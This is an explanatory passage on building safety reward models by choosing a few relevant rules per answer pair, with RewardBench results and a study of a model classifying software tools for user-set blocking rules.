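Human raters can share a bias too. When ranking answers about self-harm, some raters preferred those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this in human data means relabelling many answers, whereas a better instruction to the grader applies to all of them at once. Human labels are then used mainly to check the grader, and a few hundred can be enough if they cover the cases that matter.

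### Choosing the rules for each case

A long list of rules creates a new problem, because most of them are irrelevant to any given answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, start from 100 rules and pick five for each pair of answers. They choose the rules with the highest values of

|ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B)| + γ × simᵢ,

where ψᵢ(A) and ψᵢ(B) are the ratings of the two answers under rule i, from 0 to 1. The term simᵢ measures how closely the rule matches the topic, and γ sets how much that counts. The answer with the higher average rating under the five rules becomes the preferred one.

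If two answers differ by 0.7 on a rule about weapons and are equal on every other rule, their averages over all 100 rules differ by 0.007. Their averages over five rules, including the weapons rule, differ by 0.14, and small errors in the other ratings are less likely to reverse that difference.

Rating every answer under 100 rules would be slow, so a smaller model, the Rule Adapter, learns to predict the five best rules. A large language model supplies all the ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one.

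| How the 1,000 pairs got their labels | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Not used (the model before this training) | 92.7 |
| Five fixed rules | 92.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 |
| GPT-4's direct preference | 93.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 |
| Five rules chosen by the Rule Adapter | 95.1 |

The last score was the highest on the public leaderboard in January 2025. The gain was small despite the top ranking. It was 2.4 points, or 18 of the 740 test questions, and came almost entirely from cases in which the model should refuse. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 93.2 percent.

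The same happened when Li and colleagues replaced the human labels in an existing preference dataset. With 5,000 pairs, the new labels raised the safety score from 91.2 to 93.7 but lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 94.0 to 89.6 percent. Like any search for extremes, the method also tends to pick out errors. If the rater badly misjudges one answer on a rule, that rule shows a large difference and is more likely to be among the five.

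Choosing the right rule doesn't help if the model misclassifies the action. Yan tested this separately from the user study, with a language model that read the descriptions of 120 software tools and sorted them into categories such as deleting or spending. When a simulated user set a category to "never", the system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. The model put 5 of 10 difficult tools in a different category when it read the same description again. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.
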